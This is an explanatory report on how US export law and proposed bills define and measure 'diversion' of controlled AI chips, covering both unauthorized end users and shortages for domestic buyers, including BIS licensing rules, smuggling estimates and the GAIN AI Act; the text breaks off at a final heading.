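# Defining diversion of controlled AI chips in export licensing decisions

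## What does "diversion" mean for AI chips that need an export license?

In the export licensing of AI chips, "diversion" has two meanings. It can mean that a controlled chip reaches a person, place or use that its license does not allow, as when a buyer resells chips to a military laboratory. It can also mean that a lawful export leaves domestic customers with fewer chips or a longer wait. US officials used the word both ways in 2026. In January they told exporters to show that sales to China would not divert factory capacity from American buyers. In November they tightened controls on five countries where they saw a high risk of diversion, meaning that chips would reach China without permission.

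Rules against diversion protect different people and require different evidence depending on which of the two meanings they use. Telling the meanings apart takes some knowledge of how the US government licenses chips and how factories make them.

### How the US government licenses chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress granted this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The government has tightened controls on chips for China since 2018, and BIS added controls on certain advanced logic chips in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls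 and China*, 2025). Exporters must apply for a license to sell these chips to Chinese customers.

The application describes the item, the parties to the sale and what the buyer will do with the goods. Under *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers the processing of applications, BIS reviews the item and its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence it has. Within nine days, BIS must ask for missing information, approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments, of which Defense and State matter most for AI chips. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and if one misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of interagency committees and, if still unresolved, to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, though the count can pause while the applicant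 answers questions. A license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and it is void from the start if the applicant obtained it with a false statement.

A license decision depends heavily on the reviewers' starting position. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal, and the applicant must give them a reason to approve. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh each application on its own facts.

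Until January 2026, applications to export Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, and its equivalents to buyers in China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved them to case-by-case review if the applicant supplies certain certifications, including one about American supply. Applications without the certifications still face the presumption. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the conditions strict. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. Case-by-case review also gives officials considerable discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of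 the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

### What goes into an AI chip

The AI chip a customer buys is an assembly of parts from several companies. The part that does the calculating is the logic die, a piece of silicon that a factory cuts from a wafer after printing circuits on it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

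The logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is eight or twelve memory dies high, with copper-filled channels running vertically through the silicon to carry signals and power. Only three companies make HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

The last step, advanced packaging, joins the logic and the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), the logic die and the HBM stacks (six in an H200) sit side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring, which lets them exchange data quickly. Every finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. For example, spare wafers do not yield more chips when there is no packaging capacity to finish them.

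Nvidia is "fabless", which means it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and has to run close to full to pay for itself, which is easier for a manufacturer with many customers than for a designer making only its own products. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, is also fabless, as are Broadcom and Marvell, which help Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips and book the manufacturing for them. This matters for export policy because companies that compete for customers also compete for capacity at TSMC and the memory makers.

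Nvidia's H200 chip belongs to its Hopper generation. Nvidia followed Hopper with Blackwell, which includes the B200, and then introduced Vera Rubin in 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is now two generations behind. It is still a powerful chip, and AMD's nearest equivalent is the MI325X.

The EAR compare chips across generations and makers using total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing speed. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Weighting by length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about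 4,500 trillion, so its TPP is about 36,000. BIS's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a separate limit. The H200 qualifies, but applications to export Blackwell chips to China still face a presumption of denial.

### End-user diversion and supply diversion

Officials use "diversion" for two problems, so it helps to name them separately. End-user diversion occurs when a controlled chip, or its computing power, reaches a person, place or use that its authorization does not allow. Supply diversion occurs when an export reduces or delays the chips available to customers in the exporting country.

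Suppose BIS licenses 1,000 H200s for an online retailer in Hangzhou, which says it will use them in its own data center to recommend products to shoppers. Within a year, the retailer sells 200 of them to a laboratory that designs missile guidance. This is end-user diversion. It would also be end-user diversion if the retailer kept the chips and let the laboratory use them over the internet, because the license covers only the uses and parties in the application. Remote access has recently become a large concern for BIS. Under its November 2026 rule, exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H200s (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) attributes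 the rule's new country controls to concern about chips going to "entities and countries of concern without authorization".

Now suppose the retailer keeps every chip and does what it promised, but the Hangzhou sale delays another customer's order. A university in Ohio that ordered AI chips from Nvidia in the same month receives them in October instead of June. This is supply diversion. Inspections of the retailer's data center would not reveal it, because the chips are where the license requires them to be.

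Supply diversion is harder to establish than end-user diversion because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. To find end-user diversion, an investigator compares a chip's location and use with the terms of its license. Those facts exist, though they may be hard to get, especially in China. To find supply diversion, someone has to use order books, prices and factory schedules to work out when the university would have got its chips if Nvidia had turned the retailer down. If TSMC had idle production lines and the memory makers had spare stacks, the retailer's order would lead to 1,000 more chips being made and would not affect the university. IFP argues that exports to China do take chips from Americans in the conditions of 2026, but accepts that new H200 production would not do so if suppliers had spare capacity.

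Either kind of diversion can happen without the other. The Hangzhou sale is supply diversion with no end-user diversion. An exporter might lose its license over such a sale today, because exporters to China must now certify, in effect, that their sales will not set back any American order. But the certification applies only to China and Macau. A licensed sale of Blackwells to a data center in Malaysia could reach the approved buyer, lengthen the queue for American buyers by just as much, and still be lawful.

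Smuggling does not always leave domestic customers short. If a trader buys older chips that have sat unsold for months, at a price no American customer would pay, and sends them under false papers to the missile laboratory, the breach is serious but no American customer loses chips they wanted. Smuggling a Blackwell in a year when Nvidia cannot fill its Blackwell orders probably does deprive a domestic customer.

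### Inventory depletion and capacity displacement

An export can take chips from domestic customers in two ways. IFP calls it inventory diversion when the exported chips already exist and capacity diversion when they have yet to be made, and it reaches different conclusions about the two for the H200.

Inventory depletion is the export of finished chips that a domestic customer would have bought. If Nvidia has 1,000 H200s in a warehouse and the Ohio university would buy 100 of them at the price the retailer is paying, shipping all 1,000 to Hangzhou deprives the university of 100 chips. If the university wanted only Blackwells and would not buy H200s at that price, the same shipment would not harm it.

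Capacity displacement is the use of scarce manufacturing inputs on chips for export when those inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for domestic customers. Suppose the warehouse is empty and Nvidia orders 1,000 new H200s for the retailer in Hangzhou. Those chips use 6,000 stacks of HBM that Nvidia had set aside for B200s, so the university's B200s arrive late. Comparing H200 orders with H200 stocks would not reveal this delay, because the university was waiting for B200s. The exported chip and the delayed chip may even come from different designers. If Nvidia secured extra production slots at TSMC for the Hangzhou order, the delay might fall on one of Google's customers.

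The two kinds of supply diversion also differ in timing. Chips in stock remain available to domestic buyers until the exporter ships them, so an agency can still keep them in the country by refusing a license. The factory commits its capacity when it starts work, which may be months before BIS decides on the application or even receives it. Refusing the license at that point cannot recover the wafers and memory, though it may leave some finished H200s for American buyers. A single large order can involve both kinds of diversion, with the exporter drawing on stock first and commissioning new chips for the rest.

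### Why supply became a licensing question

On December 8, 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the government taking a 25% cut (Fortune, 2025). While the presumption of denial held, hardly any chips of this class could lawfully go to China, so reviewers had little reason to ask whether such sales would compete with American orders. The announcement gave them a reason because chips were in short supply. TSMC's chief executive had said in November that demand for its 3-nanometer wafers, which are used in Rubin chips, was three times what it could supply, and all three HBM makers had sold their output through 2026. According to IFP, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Most of those orders would therefore need new chips from factories that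 already could not meet demand. Members of Congress had been pressing for American buyers to come first. BIS announced its new policy on January 13 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and told applicants to demonstrate that their exports would not reduce the production capacity available to US customers.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS licensed that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records a House committee released in November 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then told investors on November 17 that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops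 Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that by then Beijing had restricted H200 imports and about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Any of them that TSMC made in 2026 had used wafers, memory and packaging during the shortage, although no mainland customer had received them.

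## How is diversion to unauthorized users defined and measured?

The licenses for the H200s in storage in Hong Kong name their buyers. If someone sold a few hundred of these chips to a different company in Shenzhen, officials would call it diversion, but the EAR has no offense by that name. Neither Part 772, the glossary of the regulations, nor BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines the word.

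### What the regulations prohibit

Under the EAR, a company may need authorization to export an item from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or "transfer" it within a country, which means changing its end use or end user. End-user diversion is an informal name for doing any of these without the required authorization. The Hangzhou retailer's sale to a missile laboratory is an unauthorized transfer, even though the chips stay in China. A trader who ships servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a license makes an unauthorized reexport.

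Whether a buyer needs a license can depend on where its parent company is headquartered, not just on its own address. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a 2023 license requirement still covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies worldwide. Until November 2026, then, an independent company in Singapore could buy H200s without a license, but the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needed one.

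In the working provisions of the EAR, "diversion" usually describes a risk. BIS can require a license for a particular sale by telling the company that its goods present an unacceptable risk of "use in, or diversion to" a restricted use. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule also includes this power. The rule applies the idea of diversion risk to whole countries as well. According to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* (2026), BIS identified Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS comes closest to defining diversion in the rule's concern about chips reaching certain countries and entities "without authorization".

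Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to the five countries, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the exporter files monthly reports. BIS decides applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, 2026) that most reported cases of the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. That is a reason to look harder at the region, though reported cases also reflect where investigators and journalists have been looking.

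To punish a company, the government has to show that a particular shipment or change of use took place without authorization, but BIS can impose a license requirement based only on its judgment of what might happen, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. For example, a telephone company in Jakarta that has never dealt with a Chinese customer needs a license because of its country's rating.

### What an exporter has to know

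Chips often pass through several companies on the way to an unauthorized user. An American server maker may sell to a cloud company in Malaysia, which sells to a broker, who ships to China. Whether the server maker shares the blame depends largely on what it knew. The EAR define "knowledge" to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards or deliberately avoids the facts, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask questions, which BIS calls "self-blinding".

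BIS's May 2025 guidance lists eleven red flags that should prompt questions about an advanced-chip sale. Several concern the buyer, such as a customer that received no such chips before the October 2022 controls or whose purchases jumped afterwards, a company with almost no online presence, or a buyer that will not disclose where its parent company is based. Others concern the destination, such as a freight forwarder named as the final recipient of a large order, or a data center without enough power, cooling or floor space to run the chips. Another is a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

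None of these facts proves diversion. Any AI company founded in 2023 matches the first flag, and a buyer with falsified paperwork might match none of them. The guidance therefore also recommends a certificate from the customer naming the end user and intended use, a written statement from the data center, and preferably a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor. BIS asks for more scrutiny of data centers with capacity for more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips.

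Lawyers saw the guidance as part of a wider expansion of what companies are supposed to know. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that companion guidance on Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". Once BIS has announced that certain chips probably break the rules, a company that handles them will struggle to claim it didn't know.

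In 2025 guidance, BIS warned cloud providers and their suppliers about training AI models for Chinese companies, but they needed a license only if they knew the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Beijing software company could generally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia for commercial work.

### How renting a chip became diversion

In January 2026 BIS made customer checks against unauthorized remote access a condition of H200 sales to China. In November it went much further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Federal Register document 2026-23529), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the effective date as November 19.

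The control on data centers is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Its license threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the total for all the chips involved, or about 750 H200s. The control covers companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

Suppose a data center in Spain buys 5,000 H200s for European customers, which requires no license. A year later it agrees to rent 800 of them to a software company in Beijing. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so the data center must first get authorization from BIS. This requirement rests on the EAR's concept of a transfer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within a country. Renting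 the chips out without a license would therefore be end-user diversion, even though they stay in the same racks under the same owner.

Dividing the 800 chips between two buildings would not avoid the control if the sites pool their computing power, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Renting through an intermediary would not avoid it either, because the control covers a customer outside the embargoed countries that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data center will not supply information about its customers, the supplier will be presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

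Smaller arrangements can also need a license. Section 744.23 of the EAR already controlled exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now states that this includes a Chinese company remotely using more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies receiving the hardware. BIS advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Under BIS's interpretation, some rentals that providers considered lawful were unauthorized before November.

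The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. If the Hangzhou retailer rented chips abroad only to recommend products, its supplier could avoid the license requirement by reporting the arrangement to BIS. Using the same chips to write product descriptions would fall outside the exception, because that generates new text. However, Katten points out that the rule's introduction appears to require a license for recommender systems after 90 days, so the exception may not apply after that. Data centers already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have the same 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

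The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but that Congress has not enacted. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. The argument for the rule is that it regulates chips, which are plainly subject to the EAR, and that a change in who uses them is a change of end use. The argument against it is that BIS is licensing a service and calling it a transfer. If a court accepted that objection, a Chinese company's use of rented chips might again be lawful, even though nothing physical had changed.

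### How a US bill and EU law treat diversion

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, is more specific than the EAR about which problems it covers. Advanced chips would need a location-verification mechanism before export. License holders would have to notify BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in a different place or had gone to a different user than the license application stated, or that someone had tampered with it. Each of these can be checked against the application or the original hardware.

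Location verification would help find the H200s that left a Malaysian data center for Shenzhen. One method times signals between the chip and servers in known places, since a signal cannot travel faster than light. But the chips in the Spanish data center would pass this test while a company in Beijing was using them remotely, so the supplier would still have to examine customer records.

Article 15 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, requires national authorities to take into account "considerations about intended end-use and the risk of diversion" when they decide on a license application. It does not define diversion or set a threshold for the risk. It also refers authorities to the EU's common rules on arms exports, under which they consider whether the buyer might divert goods within its own country or reexport them under undesirable conditions. Authorities can refuse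 a license because of the risk of diversion without showing that the buyer has diverted anything before.

### Counting chips that reach China without permission

Researchers have to estimate diversion indirectly because smugglers do not publish their sales. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The search provides good evidence about actual users, but it misses every private company that buys without a public contract. Even the recorded purchases were hard to find because sellers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions.

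The most detailed estimate of the whole trade comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" had been smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, the chip that preceded the H200. An H200 also counts as one because it performs the same number of 8-bit operations per second, and a B200 counts as about 2.3. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

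Juniewicz counts chips and servers that people physically moved into China in violation of US controls. Her estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, which was generally lawful in the period it covers. The estimate cannot be used to measure diversion under the November 2026 definition, and adding the rentals would raise the total but change what it measures.

The calculation estimates the same quantity from two sides. On the export side, Juniewicz collected indictments and press investigations alleging that chips had left legitimate supply chains, for a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of these come from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least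 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites accounted for the equivalent of only about 86,000.

She then discounted the allegations that might be false or exaggerated and scaled up the rest for undetected smuggling. A simplified version shows that the estimate depends heavily on the second step. Counting Supermicro at three-quarters of the alleged amount and Megaspeed at half, the midpoints of her ranges, leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Applying her median of 80% for the accuracy of the reports reduces that to about 150,000. The true total would then be around 600,000 if investigators and journalists had found a quarter of all smuggling, about 190,000 if they had found 80%, and about 1.5 million if they had found 10%. The full model, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6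 million for this side.

The width of the range comes mostly from the assumed detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Juniewicz based her median of about 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. She argues that smugglers are easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a few very large cases could mean either that investigators have caught the main operators or that the trade is big enough to hide many more. Her text gives the upper end of the detection range as 80%, while a note gives 60%.

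The Chinese side of the estimate starts with dealers, many of whom advertise because selling these chips inside China is not illegal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Juniewicz adapted the CNAS method, multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, she used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After she allowed for buyers who do not use dealers, her median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

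The final figure is an average of the random draws from both sides, with more weight on the export side. The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but ranges this wide would overlap even if one were badly wrong. They are also not fully independent, because some press reports cover both the export and the resale of the same chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. That estimate also started from CNAS's work, so its closeness to Epoch AI's figure is weaker support than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

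Customs records offer a check that does not depend on dealers or indictments. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of that size would be expected if traders had declared servers as something else when leaving Malaysia. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and the category includes servers not subject to export controls.

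### Why prosecutions give a smaller number

The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Supermicro case accounts for most of the value in Juniewicz's list of US cases. Three smaller cases, involving Hao Global, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions, add only about 3,500 H100-equivalents combined.

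She equates Supermicro's $2.5 billion with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $17,700 each. At that price, her median estimate of 660,000 would be worth about $12 billion, and her full range $5 billion to $28 billion. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because the H100s in her list cost about $25,000 each. The Supermicro case would account for about a fifth of the trade at her median estimate.

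Undetected smuggling explains part of the difference. Timing explains more, since prosecutors may investigate for years before filing charges, and BIS had put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's alleged front company long before the indictment was public. Some cases also fall under other countries' jurisdiction, and dealers inside China break no Chinese law.

The value in an indictment can also overstate diversion, because prosecutors can charge people with conspiring to smuggle chips that never arrived. The Supermicro indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May of 2025, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. These are allegations until a court rules on them. A shipment's value also depends on which price is used, because smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged.

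Measures of diversion can give very different totals for the same case. Megaspeed's missing processors count as about 111,000 H100-equivalents in Juniewicz's list of allegations, between zero and that full amount in her model, and zero in a count of prosecutions. Commerce opened its investigation of the company in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police the next month. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) announced no charges, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reported in December that prosecutors were still seeking information from Nvidia, which they regard as a witness, and that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware.

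## Which tests of harm to domestic buyers do statutes and bills contain?

A count of smuggled chips leaves out lawful sales abroad that made American customers wait. The US government wrote its older rules on such delays for goods like scrap metal and surgical masks. Since 2025, members of Congress have been trying to write a rule for AI chips.

### Older tests for scarce goods

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main US law on dual-use exports before 2018, allowed the government to restrict exports to protect the economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials". For scrap metal, the Act let an industry petition the Commerce Department, which had to determine whether exports had risen significantly relative to domestic supply and demand, and whether this had resulted in a domestic shortage or a significant price increase. Exports had to be at least as important as any other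 cause of the shortage or price increase, which had to threaten the economy or one of its industries.

Anyone who wanted to restrict AI chip exports on these grounds today would struggle to show that exports caused the shortage. American cloud companies have ordered so many chips that their own demand is probably a larger cause than sales to China.

Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018. Its replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, lists national security and foreign policy as the reasons for controlling exports, and its statement of policy does not include shortages at home. Part 754 of the EAR still contains "short supply controls", but these do not cover chips. They apply to a few goods, including unprocessed western red cedar and horses shipped by sea for slaughter.

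The 2018 Act does protect one domestic customer, the federal government. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815, BIS must assess how a proposed export would affect the defense industrial base and deny the license if there would be a "significant negative impact". The Act defines this as any of three effects: lower availability of an item produced in the United States that the Defense Department or another agency is likely to buy for national security, lower US production of an item that resulted from federally funded research, or the loss of workers whose skills are needed to keep making such items in the country. A delay to a university's order would not count, and a delay to the Pentagon's order of H200s probably would not either, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The provision could matter more for AI chips as TSMC expands production in Arizona.

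The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a much looser test in April 2020, when hospitals were running out of protective equipment. Under a temporary rule, customs officers held export shipments of respirators, surgical masks and gloves while FEMA decided whether to release them, buy them or send them back to the domestic market. FEMA considered domestic need, supply chain disruption, signs of hoarding or price-gouging, the quantity and quality of the shipment, humanitarian concerns and diplomatic relations. It did not have to give any factor a particular weight.

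FEMA also exempted manufacturers with long-standing foreign customers if they had sold at least 80% of their US production of the item domestically over the previous year. This threshold is easy to check from sales records, but it does not show whether a given shipment deprived a domestic buyer. A manufacturer that met it could keep exporting masks while a nearby hospital had none.

### The right of first refusal in the GAIN AI Act

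In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a test specifically for AI chips in an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, printed in the *Congressional Record* as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), was based on the premise that exports were already hurting American buyers. One of its findings was that production for embargoed countries was using capacity "that would otherwise be used to fabricate chips for United States persons".

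The amendment would have given Americans a right of first refusal, meaning a chance to buy the chips before the exporter could sell them to China. A company that decided on such a sale would have had to publish a notice with the price and quantity and wait at least 15 business days. If a US person asked to buy some or all of the chips on the same terms, the company would have had to give that buyer preference. The Commerce Department would have run an online portal for the notices, and small buyers could have combined their requests to match the full quantity.

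This right would protect domestic customers from inventory depletion, because the Ohio university could claim some of the Hangzhou retailer's H200s at the retailer's price. It would not help a buyer waiting for B200s, because the notice would not include them.

The exporter also had to certify that it had "no current backlog" of American requests for the chip or a comparable one, and that it could not foresee the export creating a backlog or reducing the capacity of production lines making that chip for Americans. This extended the test to displaced production capacity.

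Finally, the exporter could not give foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gave Americans. This clause was broader than the rest of the certification because it covered foreign buyers everywhere. Under a literal reading, Nvidia could have lost its license to sell a chip to China by giving a Japanese cloud company a special discount on the same chip. The amendment did not explain how to treat ordinary volume discounts, which a large foreign buyer might receive when a small American university did not.

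BIS would have to deny any application that lacked the certification, which is stricter than a presumption of denial. The amendment left Commerce to set penalties for false statements and to develop "metrics and procedures" for detecting a backlog or a loss of capacity.

### How the versions differ

Two later bills kept the same title and basic design. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885, the House's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, on October 31. Banks, Warren and four other senators sponsored a standalone Senate *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. Both bills specified terms that the amendment had left open.

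| | Notice to American buyers | American orders that block a license | Effect on production for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate amendment | Price and quantity; at least 15 business days | Any "backlog" for the same or a "comparable" chip, with neither term defined | No foreseeable loss of capacity for the same chip; no time limit |
| Standalone Senate bill | At least 15 business days; no duty to publish prices or customers | Documented orders that will miss standard lead times, for the same chip or one with a similar production process, infrastructure or supply | No reasonably foreseeable loss of critical capacity for the same or a similar chip within 12 months |
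| H.R. 5885 | At least 15 days; Commerce decides what to publish | Documented orders that will miss standard lead times, for the same or a "comparable" chip, with "comparable" undefined | No reasonably foreseeable loss of capacity for the same or a similar chip within 12 months |

A hypothetical order shows how much the definition of a backlog matters. Suppose Nvidia applies in July to sell the Hangzhou retailer 1,000 H200s that are already in a warehouse. Nvidia has published the notice, no American buyer has come forward, and it charges Americans the same price. The Ohio university has a purchase order from June for 100 B200s, which Nvidia has promised for October. The standard wait is five months.

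The Senate amendment would probably block the sale. In ordinary business usage, a backlog is all the orders a company has accepted but not yet filled, so it includes the university's order. The B200 also looks comparable to the H200, since Nvidia sells both to data centers for the same kind of work. Nvidia could dispute either point, but it would risk penalties for a false certification.

H.R. 5885 would let the application through to BIS's ordinary review. The university's order is documented, but Nvidia expects to fill it within the standard time, so it is not a backlog. Exporting finished chips takes no production capacity, so the 12-month forecast would not block the application either.

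If a fault at a packaging plant delayed the university's B200s until January, the order would become a backlog under both later bills. The standalone Senate bill would count the B200 as comparable to the H200, because both chips depend on HBM and TSMC's packaging lines, and H.R. 5885 could be read the same way. BIS would then have to refuse the license even though keeping the H200s in the warehouse would not get the university its B200s any sooner, because the backlog clause applies if an American buyer is waiting, whether or not the export caused the delay.

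The result also depends on the buyer. If the retailer's Singapore subsidiary ordered the chips for a data center there, the Senate amendment would not require a certification, because its requirement depended on the country of destination. H.R. 5885 would, because it also covered any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a country of concern.

The later bills rely on a "standard lead time," but lead times lengthen in a shortage. If the normal wait for a B200 grew from five months to twelve, a seven-month-old order would no longer count as late, and the measured backlog would shrink even as customers waited longer. An agency applying this test would need to fix the standard at a date before the shortage or use one from a normal year, and neither bill specifies which.

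The two later bills set a better test than the amendment for what an exporter must predict. The amendment required a company only to certify that it "cannot foresee" harm, which rewards companies for not looking for it. Both later bills tie the forecast to material information the company knows, including what it tells investors. A chip designer that told shareholders supply would limit its sales for the next four quarters could hardly then certify that it foresaw no backlog.

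A university needs to know the price to judge an offer, but publishing it shows AMD what Nvidia is charging in China. The amendment put American buyers first on this point. The standalone Senate bill protected the exporter, which would not have to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. The bill did not explain how a buyer would decide whether to respond.

Each version protects "United States persons", which include American companies operating abroad, so an American cloud company could claim priority for chips going to its data center in Norway. The two later bills went further and exempted "trusted" American companies from existing license requirements for chips that they own and run outside the countries of concern, provided they keep most of their computing power in the United States. The university might still have to wait behind an American company's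 overseas data center rather than a Chinese retailer. In January 2026, BIS instead protected US end use, meaning chips for use in the United States.

### Why the GAIN AI Act did not become law

The Senate passed its defense bill on October 9, 2025, with a provision giving American buyers priority, according to *"America First" for AI Chips*, a blog post by the law firm Baker Botts. House and Senate negotiators, who write the single final text, left the provision out in December.

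Eastland, writing for Bloomberg, attributes the removal to lobbying that Nvidia led and the White House supported. At a Senate hearing a year later, Warren said that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Trump allowed H200 sales to China in the same month that Congress dropped its attempt to give American buyers priority.

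Banks' office says that the administration's H200 rule of January 2026 incorporated the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act, in a release reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). However, the rule does not give American buyers a right of first refusal.

### The test in the AI OVERWATCH Act

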